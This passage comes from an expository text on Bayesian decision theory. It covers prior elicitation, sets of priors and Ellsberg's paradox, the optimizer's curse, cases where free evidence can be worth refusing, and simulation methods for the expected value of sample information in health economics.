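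Later work found that brief training and arithmetic adjustments can improve people's probabilities. *Developing expert political judgment* reports that, in four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, training that lasted less than an hour made forecasts 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than those of a control group. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that analysts who had learned a method for weighing competing hypotheses did slightly worse than those who had not. But the researchers cut the mean error by 61 per cent when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaged them across analysts. This supports Raiffa's habit of looking for contradictions, although the researchers resolved them without going back to the analysts.

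Statisticians still seldom elicit priors in this way. In their 2021 review, *Prior Knowledge Elicitation*, Petrus Mikkola and colleagues judged the field fairly far from having tools that would change how people build models. They thought the existing methods took too much time and effort and did not fit well into the rest of a Bayesian analysis.

### How exact the launch firm's prior must be

People's probability estimates are rough, so the launch firm needs to know how far off its prior of 0.4 can be before it should change its plan. If p is the probability of strong demand, launching at once is worth 150p − 50, the testing plan is worth 95p − 20, and staying out is worth 0.

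| Prior for strong demand | Launch at once | Test, launch if favourable | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −35 | −10.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −20 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 37 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 55 | 46.5 | 0 |

The testing plan is best for any probability between the limits already found, about 0.21 and 0.55, so the firm has to decide only whether its probability lies in that range, not whether it is 0.35 or 0.45.

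A firm also loses little from a mistake near the limits. If it tests when careful thought would have given a probability of 0.6, it gives up 3 out of 40. A larger mistake loses more, for example 10.5 if careful thought would have given 0.1. How much effort a firm puts into its prior should therefore depend on where its first rough estimate falls.

The limits change with the price of the test. At a price of 15, testing is best only for priors between 0.32 and 0.36, and a firm with a prior of 0.4 should launch without testing. Although this range is narrow, the firm does not need a very exact prior. At that price, testing beats the best alternative by at most 1.7, so a firm that misses the range loses little.

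A large sample often makes the prior less important, but Raiffa and Schlaifer warned against relying on this. They compared three very different priors for the fraction of successes in a process. The first is uniform. The second, a beta prior with r′ = 0.01 and n′ = 0.02, puts nearly all its probability close to 0 and 1. The third puts 0.49 on exactly 0, 0.49 on exactly 1, and spreads the remaining 0.02 evenly in between. After 10 successes in 100 trials, the posterior means are 0.108, 0.100 and 0.108, and few decisions would depend on the difference.

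After no successes in 100 trials, the posterior means are about 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000004. If the successes are defective parts, and screening is worthwhile when more than one part in a thousand is defective, a factory with the first prior should screen and a factory with either of the others should not. So nobody can assume in advance that a hundred observations will make the prior unimportant.

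### Sets of priors

Some critics think that even a carefully elicited prior can be more precise than the evidence justifies. A firm that has launched hundreds of similar products, 40 per cent of them successfully, and a firm that has never launched anything might both state a 0.4 probability of success. The launch calculation would then give them the same plan. These critics think the second firm should use a set of priors instead of one, because its evidence fits a range of probabilities.

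The economist Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known evidence for this view in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. One ball is drawn, and a correct bet on its color wins 100 dollars. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both choices, because the first implies that the probability of black is below 1/3 and the second implies that it is above 1/3.

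These choices violate the sure-thing principle, because within each pair the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself, when tested, wanted to keep such choices even after thinking them over. Raiffa was inclined to make them but felt guilty about it, and Schlaifer did not make them.

Someone with a set of priors needs a rule for acting on it. One rule, gamma-minimax (gamma denotes the set), is to choose the plan whose largest average loss over the priors in the set is smallest. This is Wald's minimax if the set contains every possible prior, and Raiffa and Schlaifer's calculation if it contains only one. The rule explains Ellsberg's choices. The probability of black might be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the lowest chance of winning a bet on black is 0, compared with 1/3 for red. The lowest chance for "red or yellow" is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for "black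 or yellow". In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived behaviour of this kind from axioms like Savage's, with a weaker form of independence.

For the launch firm, suppose the set runs from 0.3 to 0.6. In the worst case, launching at once loses 5, staying out earns 0, and the testing plan earns 8.5, so the firm should test. If the set runs from 0.1 to 0.6, the testing plan loses 10.5 in the worst case, so the firm should stay out, even though testing would earn 37 at a probability of 0.6. A firm that instead minimises its largest shortfall from the best plan would test, because testing falls short by at most 10.5, compared with 35 for launching and 40 for staying out.

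The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, which allows any plan that is best for at least one prior in the set. With the wider set, the rule allows all three plans.

Strat (2013), in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, gives a rule for choosing a value between the best and worst cases. In his example, a player pays 6 dollars to spin a carnival wheel with ten equal sectors and wins the amount on the sector it lands on. Four sectors show 1 dollar, two show 5, two show 10, one shows 20, and one is hidden. The hidden sector could hold anything from 1 to 20 dollars, so a spin is worth between 5.50 and 7.40 dollars on average. Strat asks the player for the probability, ρ, that the hidden amount is the one the player would have chosen (20 dollars) rather than the one the owner would have chosen (1 dollar). A spin is then worth 5.50 + 1.90ρ dollars, and the player should pay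 if ρ is above about 0.26. But ρ is a subjective probability, so the player still ends up with a single prior.

Raiffa published a reply to Ellsberg in the same year. Suppose a person with Ellsberg's preferences first tosses a fair coin. Under plan A, heads means a bet on red and tails a bet on "black or yellow". Under plan B, heads means a bet on black and tails a bet on "red or yellow". Whichever way the coin lands, plan A gives him the bet he prefers, so he should prefer plan A. Yet each plan wins with probability one half whatever the colour of the ball, so he is claiming to prefer one of two identical gambles.

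Defenders of sets of priors agree that the two plans are identical, but deny that a person who prefers each part of plan A must prefer the whole. They argue that the coin removes the uncertainty about the colours, so mixing two bets can be worth more than either bet alone. Denying this step means rejecting independence, which Raiffa and Schlaifer nicknamed "pigs is pigs", and also giving up their form of folding back.

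Subjectivists also object that the worst-case probability depends on the decision being made. If the launch firm's set of probabilities for strong demand runs from 0.1 to 0.6, it stays out because the probability could be as low as 0.1. It would also refuse a side bet that pays 50 if demand is weak and costs 50 if demand is strong, because the probability could be as high as 0.6. Subjectivists conclude that the firm has changed its opinion of demand between the two offers, while defenders of the set say it has been cautious both times.

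In practice, subjectivists and people who use a set of priors often do the same work. A subjectivist who is unsure of the prior runs a sensitivity analysis, which amounts to checking every prior in a set. If one plan is best throughout, as the testing plan is from 0.3 to 0.5, the dispute doesn't affect the decision. It matters when the best plan changes within the set. The subjectivist then thinks harder and picks a number, whereas someone with a set applies a rule such as gamma-minimax and may also face dilation, in which new evidence widens the range of probabilities.

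### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) gives an argument for priors that appeals even to people who would rather trust the data alone. When someone estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate, that option will tend to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. This is because an option is more likely to come out on top when its error is favourable. If three options are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54.

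Suppose the firm with the process problem is comparing ten new processes. As before, its prior for the gain from each has mean 2 and standard deviation 10, and it runs 16 trial batches of each, so each estimate has a standard error of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 24, but the true gain from that process will average only about 13. The firm can correct this overestimate by using its prior. In the formula for the posterior mean, the 16 batches count as much as the prior, so an estimate of 24 becomes (16 × 2 + 16 × 24)/32 = 13.

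When every process has had the same trial, this adjustment lowers the firm's expectations without changing its choice. The choice can change if the trials differ in size. Suppose 4 batches of one process give an estimate of 30, and 16 batches of another give an estimate of 20. The firm would choose the first without a prior, but the posterior means are 7.6 and 11, so it should choose the second. The estimate of 30 comes from so few batches that most of it is probably luck.

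The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the prior. If the prior standard deviation is too small, as the calibration studies suggest it often is, the firm will discount good evidence too heavily. When the firm has several similar options, it can estimate the spread of their true values from the estimates, much as Robbins used the average of many observations to move his cut-off. Classical statisticians also have ways to correct for choosing the largest of several estimates, so a prior is not the only remedy for the curse.

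## Whether free evidence is ever worth refusing

A poor prior can lead the launch firm to misjudge what a test is worth, but by the firm's own calculations, no test of demand so far has had a negative value before costs. Even the poor test, which was favourable almost as often when demand was weak as when it was strong, was worth 0. The expected value of sample information is never negative, whatever the experiment, prior or payoffs, so someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to refuse free evidence.

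### Why the average of the maxima wins

The table shows how much each act contributes to the firm's expected payoff under each result of the original test. For example, launching after an unfavourable result contributes 0.08 × 100 − 0.42 × 50 = −13.

| Test result | Launch | Do not launch | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Unfavourable | −13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 23 |

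The test raises the most a firm can get from 10 to 23, because it lets the firm choose the larger entry in each row instead of one column for both rows.

The general proof is no harder. Let g(z, a) be the entry for outcome z and act a, which is the sum over θ of P(θ) × P(z | θ) × u(a, θ). The theorem states that

sum over z of [maximum over a of g(z, a)] ≥ maximum over a of [sum over z of g(z, a)]

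Let a* be the best act without evidence. The largest entry in each row is at least as large as the entry for a* in that row, and adding up the rows gives the inequality. Someone who sees the outcome can still choose a*, so seeing it does not lower their expected utility.

The two sides are equal when a single act has or ties for the largest entry in every row. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, states this condition slightly too strictly by requiring the set of best acts to be the same after every outcome. If the firm's prior for strong demand were 7/11, launching would be the only best act after a favourable result, while launching and staying out would both be worth 0 after an unfavourable one. The sets would differ, but the firm would lose nothing by launching after either result, so the test would be worth nothing.

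The theorem is about averages taken before the evidence arrives, so true evidence can still do harm. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives an example in which a person thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so he stays in. If he learns that it is not raining, going out is worth 10 on average, so he goes. If it is windy, he then gets 6 instead of the 8 he would have had without the evidence. But finding out whether it is raining before he decides is worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8 ≈ 9.3 on average, which is more than 8.

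### From Ramsey to Good

Frank Ramsey proved in the 1920s that free evidence never lowers the expected value of the best available act. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, two pages of his notes first printed in 1990, treats that value as a function of the probability p of some unknown fact. For the launch firm, this function is 0 up to p = 1/3 and 150p − 50 after that, so its graph bends upwards. The test moves p from 0.4 to either 0.16 or 0.64, with equal probability. The function averages 23 over those two points, compared with 10 at p = 0.4. The average can never be the lower of the two, because a straight line joining two points on a graph that bends upwards lies on or above the curve between them.

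Ramsey assumed that people adjust their acts continuously, as a firm does when it chooses how much to produce. The curve then bends everywhere, so any evidence that changes p has a positive value. Suppose demand is 1 if strong and 0 if weak, and a firm can set its output anywhere between 0 and 1, losing 100 times the squared difference between output and demand. The poor test is worth about 0.23 to this firm, though it is worthless to a firm that can only launch or stay out.

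The note lay in an archive until the philosopher Brian Skyrms found it in 1986. In 1931 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who had spent a year at Cambridge, published an argument that a person who bets with more information expects to gain at least as much. Savage proved a version of this result in 1954. The British statistician I. J. Good, whose three-page 1967 paper became the standard reference, listed Raiffa and Schlaifer's treatment of sample information among the works that partly anticipated his.

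Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Some philosophers held that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view, a horse's chance of winning given only its jockey's name is as correct as its chance given everything the bettor knows. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer to bet using the second probability. Good replied that the bettor expects to do at least as well with it. One objection was that this justifies collecting new evidence, but not using evidence one already has. Good answered that looking up one's own records is also an observation, and usually takes little effort.

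### What the proof takes for granted

The proof relies on several assumptions that Good and his predecessors mostly left unstated:

- One person sees the evidence and chooses the act, and nobody else reacts to it.
- That person maximises expected utility with a single prior.
- The person will update by Bayes' theorem and then choose the best act.
- The act does not change the probabilities of the states.
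- Gathering the evidence leaves every act available, with the same payoffs.
- The probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability of an infinite list of separate outcomes is the sum of their individual probabilities.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates the requirement that acts stay available with an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry, and he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier, which used it up. If the match has a 0.9 chance of being dry and a dry match will be worth 100, the untested match has an expected value of 90 and the tested one is worth nothing. The market test that alerted a rival to the launch firm's product did the same kind of damage.

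### People who will not use the evidence well

Skyrms also imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. Another of his examples is a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. If the launch firm expected to launch only after an unfavourable result, the free test would lower the value of its plan from 10 to −13, so it should refuse the test.

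People can also learn without observing a definite outcome. Suppose a manager will overhear a conversation about the test and expects to end up with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.2 for strong demand, each equally likely, without being able to say what she heard. The firm's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20, more than the 10 from launching at once. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds if the person trusts the change, meaning that her probability now, given that she will end up at 0.6, is also 0.6. The prisoner does not trust his worm in this way.

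In 1978 the decision analyst Rex Brown proposed, as a deliberate heresy, that analysts could assign probabilities to their clients' later acts, as they would to any other uncertain event, instead of assuming that clients would choose the best act. Suppose the launch firm's record suggests that it will launch 70 per cent of the time after a favourable result and, because its executives get attached to their projects, 50 per cent of the time after an unfavourable one. The test plan is then worth 0.7 × 23 − 0.5 × 13 = 9.6 before costs. Launching at once is worth 10, so even a free test has a value of −0.4.

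Brown's method is a sensible way to predict what an organisation will do, but the probabilities of the acts are not enough to value the test. If the executives launch after an unfavourable result because they have since heard encouraging news that the tree leaves out, launching is no longer worth −26 in those cases, and the test may be well worth having. The analyst therefore also has to judge how demand is related to the later act. The method is harder to accept as advice to a single person, because someone who foresees a bad choice can sometimes prevent it.

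Pettigrew describes a different failure, adapted from an example by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A person glances at an unmarked clock whose hand can be in one of four positions. She thinks them equally likely, and the glance rules out only the position opposite the true one. If the hand is at 1, she learns that it is at 4, 1 or 2. Two of these three positions are even, so she accepts a bet that wins 4 if the position is even and loses 6 if it is odd, and she loses. The same happens at each of the other positions, with a bet on odd when the hand is at an even one. If she had not looked, she would have turned down both bets.

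Raiffa and Schlaifer's form excludes this case. Their decision maker has a probability for each outcome in each state, and the outcome "4, 1 or 2" occurs only when the hand is at 1, so if she saw it, she would know from Bayes' theorem exactly where the hand is. The example matters only for people who can't tell which piece of evidence they have received, or don't know when they would have received it.

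### Acts that are evidence about the state

In Newcomb's problem, a person's act is evidence of the state but does not affect it. An experimenter has used a psychological test to predict whether the person will take only an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. She put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose her predictions are right nine times in ten.

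Evidential decision theory values an act by the probabilities of the states given that the person does it. Taking one box is then worth 900,000 dollars and taking both is worth 101,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one. Suppose the experimenter offers a free look inside the opaque box, and warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. Anyone who looks will take both boxes, because that is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever the opaque box contains. Looking is therefore worth 101,000 dollars on average, and the evidential decision theorist would pay up to 799,000 not to look.

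Causal decision theorists count only what the act brings about, so they take both boxes in any case and do not mind looking. Pettigrew reports a general result that Michael Nielsen published in 2024 about theories that value an act by the probabilities a person would have on the supposition that he does it. In such a theory, free evidence never has a negative value if and only if the supposition shifts the probability of each possible world to the worlds that the act would make actual, which makes the theory a kind of causal theory. Opponents of evidential decision theory can use this result against it. Its defenders can answer that looking really is bad news, since people who look usually find the box empty.

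### Evidence that other people can see

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can make everybody worse off. Suppose a river will flood one of two farms, each with probability 1/2. The farm that escapes will yield 100 and the other nothing, and each farmer's utility is the square root of what he gets. If neither knows which farm will flood, they can agree to split the harvest, which gives each of them 50 and a utility of 7.1. If a free forecast names the farm before they sign, the lucky farmer will not share. Before the forecast, each farmer's expected utility is then 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as from a certain 25, so each would give up as much as half of his 50 to stop the forecast.

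Evidence can also harm the only person who sees it, if others know that he has seen it. Suppose a car is worth either 0 or 100 to its owner, with equal probability, and 20 more than that to a buyer. If neither knows its condition, the owner values it at 50 and the buyer at 70, and they can trade at 60. If the buyer knows that the owner has inspected it, she will suspect that he is selling because it is bad. An owner of a good car will not take less than 100, so only bad cars are for sale, at a price of perhaps 10. The owner's expected value falls from 60 to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, so he is better off if the buyer knows he has not inspected the car.

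These cases do not contradict the theorem, because other people's reactions change the payoffs. Raiffa and Schlaifer's utility function can include the damage, but calling the forecast free is then misleading, even though nobody pays for it.

### Probabilities that are only finitely additive

Savage's postulates guarantee that probabilities add up over finitely many mutually exclusive events, but not over infinitely many. A person who obeys them may therefore think every positive whole number equally likely. Each number then has probability 0, although some number is certain to come up. Statisticians who use flat priors over an unlimited range do something similar.

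In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld asked when a Bayesian can design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a hypothesis. This can happen when probabilities are only finitely additive, but not when they are countably additive, because the prior is then an average of the possible posteriors.

Suppose a hypothesis has probability 1/2. If it is true, a machine prints each positive whole number n with probability 1/2ⁿ. If it is false, the machine chooses "uniformly" from all the positive whole numbers, so each has probability 0. Whatever number appears, the posterior probability of the hypothesis will be 1, and a person observing the machine knows this in advance. The person is offered a bet that wins 50 if the hypothesis is true and loses 100 if it is false. Before seeing the number, the person values the bet at −25 and declines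 it, but after seeing any number, the person will accept it. By the person's present probabilities, it is therefore rational to pay up to 25 not to see the number.

The harm appears only when the range of numbers is infinite. If a false hypothesis meant a uniform choice from the first thousand numbers, the person would accept the bet only after seeing a number from 1 to 8. This would happen 99.6 per cent of the time if the hypothesis was true and 0.8 per cent of the time if it was false, so seeing the number would be worth about 24.5, nearly as much as perfect information. The value approaches +25 as the range grows, then jumps to −25 when the range becomes infinite, which is a good reason to distrust the infinite version as an idealisation of any real problem. Goldstein (2001), in *Avoiding foregone conclusions*, offers a resolution within the theory of finitely additive probability, and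 also considers its use for finite approximation. Requiring countable additivity avoids the paradox, but it does not follow from Savage's postulates and so needs a separate justification.

### Dilation

People with a set of priors may face dilation, in which the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman gave it that name in 1993.

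A friend tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose probability of heads, h, is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. He offers a woman a bet that wins 60 if the fair coin landed heads and loses 40 if it landed tails. The bet has an expected value of 10, regardless of the second coin. Before she decides, he offers to tell her for free whether the coins match. The probability that the fair coin landed heads is h if they match and 1 − h if they don't, so either answer would change her probability from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.1 to 0.9. At 0.1, the bet's expected value is −30. If she judges acts by their worst expected value, as the gamma-minimax rule requires, she will refuse the bet after either answer, so hearing the answer loses her an expected gain of 10.

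With a single value for h, the theorem applies as usual. If h is 0.8, the bet is worth 40 after a match and −20 after a mismatch, so she bets only after a match. Since a match has probability 1/2, the answer raises the value of her position from 10 to 20.

She could also resolve in advance to take the bet whatever the friend tells her. Judged as a whole, this plan is worth 10 under every prior in the set. But if she applies her rule again after hearing the answer, she must refuse the bet. The normal and extensive forms, which agree for anyone with a single prior, therefore lead to different choices here. Under Isaac Levi's more permissive rule, she may either accept or refuse the bet after hearing the answer, so she cannot count on the 10.

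*Can free evidence be bad?* presents this as a conflict between two attractive positions, that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence and that rational people may have imprecise beliefs. It finds that Good's theorem fails for the plausible existing rules for acting on imprecise beliefs, and that much depends on how one solves problems with several steps. Subjectivists take the conflict as a reason to insist on a single prior. A defender of sets of priors can reply that the answer ties the fair coin to one about which the agent knows almost nothing, so it is reasonable for her to hesitate. This makes the wider range easier to understand, but it does not explain why she should give up a bet that every prior in her set favoured before she asked.

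### Information aversion without expected utility

People with a single prior can also refuse free evidence if they do not maximise expected utility. For example, they might follow the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, published in 2013. It starts with the worst payoff and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function returns the probability itself, the result is expected utility. If it squares the probability, it describes someone cautious.

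Suppose the launch firm squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. Launching at once is worth −50 + 0.4² × 150 = −26, so it stays out. After a favourable test, launching would be worth −50 + 0.64² × 150 = 11.4, so it would launch. Before the test, however, the plan to launch only after a favourable result gives a loss of 50 with probability 0.18, nothing with probability 0.5 and a gain of 100 with probability 0.32. That plan is worth −50 + 0.82² × 50 + 0.32² × 100 = −6.1. The firm would therefore pay up to about 6 to avoid a free test, because it knows it would launch after a favourable result.

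Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proved that everyone who violates independence faces some choice like this. Suppose a person prefers Y to X, but prefers a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z. She must choose between the two mixtures, but can first learn whether the random event that settles the mixture has occurred. If she doesn't learn, she takes the mixture with X. If she does, she will choose Y when the event has occurred and get Z otherwise, which amounts to the mixture with Y. She declines to learn because she likes that mixture less. For the cautious firm, X is staying out after a favourable result, Y is launching after a favourable result, and Z is staying out after an unfavourable one.

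Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, pointed out that this depends on the same event settling both mixtures. If a separate event settles each one, the same person may welcome the news. Sobel still thought it a serious challenge that this person would sometimes refuse it. People may dislike even news that they cannot act on. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, cites experiments in which people were more averse to a risk when they saw it resolve gradually, and models someone who prefers to learn the result all at once.

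The cautious firm refuses the test because it folds back the tree and foresees what it would do after seeing the result. It could avoid the problem by taking the test and staying out whatever the result, as it now thinks best. The philosopher Edward McClennen and the economist Mark Machina defended this approach, called resolute choice. It preserves dynamic consistency, which means that people later carry out the plans they prefer now. In 1988 Peter Hammond showed that anyone who solves every tree backwards and keeps to the resulting plan must, in essence, maximise expected utility. People who reject expected utility therefore have to give something up. The resolute firm gives up judging each branch by itself, so it must pass up a launch that it values at 11.4.

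Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, worked out an example of what resolute choice involves. A chance event with probability 1/2 decides which of two choices a person will face. At the first, he can take a sure 40 dollars or an even chance of 100. At the second, he has a third option, an even chance of 112. With preferences of a kind psychologists often observe, his best plan is to gamble at both, choosing the 112 gamble at the second. If the 112 option is withdrawn, his best plan is to take the sure 40 at both, since this guarantees a gain. But if he were bound to gamble at the first, he would prefer the gamble on 100 to the sure 40 at the second. So even once he is at the second, his decision depends on what he would have done at the first. A resolute chooser has to consider events that did not happen,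 as classical statisticians do when they calculate a p-value.

Irving LaValle, who commented alongside Sobel, agreed that people who violate independence should compare whole plans. He thought this would be an enormous burden because they could no longer cut the decision tree at a convenient point.

Wakker thought every theory of rational choice should recommend accepting free information, and he criticized the alternatives to expected utility because they do not. He admitted that his argument might look circular, because if someone has a good reason to refuse information, he says that the information has changed something else, such as the person's desires. David Kelsey, the third commentator, thought the value of information should follow from more basic assumptions rather than be one of them. His hardest case was a person who may carry a gene that will kill him at about 40. This person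 may not want a free test, even if he would do nothing differently, because he does not want to live with the knowledge.

Wakker replied that the person should be indifferent to the genetic test if knowing the result would change neither his acts nor his utilities, but that Kelsey's description suggested his utilities would change. The person can include the effect of the news in his utilities. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to have the gene or not, and that bad news would lower his utility by 40 while good news would raise it by 20. The news then lowers his utility by 10 on average, so he should take the test only if he expects that knowing the result would let him make better plans, worth more than 10.

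## What happens when the calculation is used

To compare the benefit of evidence with its price, a decision maker needs to calculate the expected value of sample information (EVSI). The launch firm could do this by hand because its market test had only two possible results. Most experiments have far more, and few have a formula for EVSI. Fleischhacker and colleagues quote Dennis Lindley, who called the question of sample size "embarrassingly difficult to answer". The formulas they list assume a loss equal to the squared error and cover yes-or-no observations, counts of events, normally distributed measurements and whole numbers up to a limit. For their own example, a demand forecast, they would have preferred a loss that treats ordering too much and ordering too little differently, because the two rarely cost the same, but no formula is available for that case.

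The backward calculation is difficult because it averages over states, takes the maximum over acts, and then averages over outcomes. The maximum prevents the two averages from being merged. Perfect information is much easier to value because the only average is over states. The analyst repeatedly draws a state from the prior and averages the best payoffs in the states drawn.

### Simulating a trial before running it

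When there is no formula for the EVSI, the analyst can estimate it by nested simulation of the experiment. The process problem has a formula, so it can be used to check the simulation. The firm's prior for the gain from switching has mean 2 and standard deviation 10, and the formula gives an EVSI of 1.93 for a trial of 16 batches. Nested simulation should give about the same figure.

1. Draw a true gain from the prior.
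2. Draw a trial average that this gain could have produced. With 16 batches, the average has a standard deviation of 10 around the true gain.
3. Set the true gain aside. Draw perhaps 1,000 gains from the posterior distribution for that trial average, and work out the mean payoff of each act.
4. Record the larger mean payoff.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 about 1,000 times, average the recorded payoffs, and subtract 2, the value of switching without a trial.

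With 1,000 simulated trials, the answer would typically be off by about 0.15. Using too few draws in step 3 biases the answer upward, as in the optimizer's curse. With 10 draws instead of 1,000, the answer would average about 2.07.

The firm's payoff is a single number, but a health-economic model may have to simulate the lives of many patients to produce one payoff. A thousand simulated trials with a thousand draws each require a million runs of the model. At one second per run, that takes more than eleven days for a single trial size. In *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013) add that when the prior is not conjugate, every simulated trial needs its own lengthy computation to produce draws from the posterior. They attribute the small number of published EVSI analyses to these difficulties.

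Their shortcut uses regression, which fits a curve to a scatter of points. The analyst simulates perhaps 10,000 pairs, each a true gain and a trial average generated from it, and plots the gains against the averages. The points are widely scattered, but the fitted curve gives the mean gain for each trial average, which is the posterior mean. In the process problem the curve is the straight line 1 + x/2, where x is the trial average. The analyst finds its height at each of the 10,000 trial averages, replaces negative heights with 0, and averages the results to get 3.93. Subtracting 2 gives the EVSI. *General-Purpose Methods for Simulating Survival Data for Expected Value of Sample Information* explains that the method needs only the simulated payoffs and data sets, so the analyst doesn't have to draw from a posterior distribution.

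Moment matching is another shortcut. Raiffa and Schlaifer proved that the variance of the posterior mean equals the prior variance minus the average posterior variance. The analyst therefore needs only a rough estimate of the average posterior variance, which takes few simulated trials. In the process problem, the prior variance is 100 and the average posterior variance is 50, so the posterior mean has a variance of 50. The analyst takes the gains already drawn from the prior, moves each one towards the mean of 2 until their variance is 50, and treats the results as posterior means. *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes* (2018) gives the number of simulated data sets as 30 to 50, compared with about 1,000 for nested simulation.

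A third method, the Gaussian approximation, is close to the approach in the 1961 book. Li, Jalal and Heath (2025), in *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation*, use the name "effective sample size" for what Raiffa and Schlaifer called n′. If the effective sample size is 10, a trial of 30 patients removes about three quarters of the prior variance. The method estimates the effective sample size, then applies such fractions to models that are not normal.

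Faster methods can save a lot of computing time. *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021) compares moment matching with nested simulation in three examples. Its version of the EVSI allows for doctors who do not take up the best treatment, much as Rex Brown wanted analysts to allow for clients who do not choose the best act. Moment matching was 6 to 60 times faster. It needed a hundredth of the model runs for the same accuracy, so it would be nearly 100 times faster with a slow model. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* compares regression with nested simulation for a trial that might follow its patients for longer. The two methods agreed well in two invented case studies, but nested simulation was extremely slow when the analysts were also unsure which survival model to use. *A guide to value of information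 methods for prioritising research* describes a free R package that calculates all the standard measures from a single set of simulated states and payoffs.

These comparisons show that the shortcuts give the same answer as the long calculation. If the model leaves out a side effect, both methods will give the same wrong value.

### Adopting a treatment and studying it further

Health economists have used Raiffa and Schlaifer's calculation more than anyone else, adapting it from business by replacing profit with health. They usually measure a treatment's payoff by its net health benefit, which is the health it produces minus the health the same money could have produced elsewhere. Both are measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. If the health service can buy one QALY for 50,000 dollars, a treatment that adds 3 QALYs and costs 100,000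 dollars has a net benefit of 3 − 2 = 1 QALY.

In 1999 the health economist Karl Claxton used this framework to separate two decisions that regulators often combine. A health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Uncertainty matters when it decides whether to pay for more research. In the process problem, there is a 42 per cent chance that the new process is worse than the old one, which is too high to pass a conventional significance test. But there is a 58 per cent chance that keeping the old process is the mistake, so a firm that cannot run a trial should switch. A firm that can run a trial should do so if the EVSI exceeds the trial's cost.

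The argument assumes that the firm can reverse its first decision without cost. Suppose the new process needs equipment that costs 1 and has no resale value. If the firm switches at once, runs a trial of 16 batches and switches back if the result is bad, it earns 3.93 − 1 = 2.93 on average, before paying for the trial. If it waits for the result, it buys the equipment only when the posterior mean is above 1, and earns 3.35. But waiting leaves the firm without the new process during the trial. If the trial takes a tenth of the process's useful life, waiting still earns more, 2.96 against 2.74. If it takes a quarter, switching at once earns slightly more, 2.45 against 2.38.

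Health services face the same choice when a new treatment requires buildings or machines. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) describes two arrangements that correspond to the firm's options. Under "approval with research", everyone can have the treatment while a trial continues. Under "only in research", the health service pays for the treatment only within the trial, so patients outside it may miss the best treatment.

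Their report was the first of two from a task force set up by ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. Like Raiffa and Schlaifer, it recommends that analysts first calculate the value of perfect information, which is the most any study could be worth. In its worked example, the best of three treatments on current evidence has an expected net benefit of 13 QALYs per patient. Always knowing the best treatment would raise the average to 15, so perfect information is worth 2 QALYs per patient. For 100 patients a year over five years, with later years discounted, the total is 943 QALYs, or about 47 million dollars if each QALY is valued at 50,000 dollars. If a study would cost less than this, the analyst next asks which facts are worth learning, and then calculates the EVSI of particular studies.

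The intermediate step can also save work. A clinical trial measures how well a drug works, but usually not what the disease costs the health service. The value of perfect information about only what the trial measures is therefore a closer upper limit on the trial's value than the value of perfect information about everything. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information using Efficient Nested Monte Carlo* (2017) points out that if this limit is low, the analyst can drop the trial without modeling its data.

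The task force also warned against fixing a quantity at a single value because there is no evidence about it. This treats the quantity as known exactly, when it needs a wide distribution. The task force also cautioned that the total depends heavily on how long the decision will remain relevant. Published studies often used one year and then ten to twenty, and the task force found no clear justification for these figures.

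### A trial of shoulder rehabilitation

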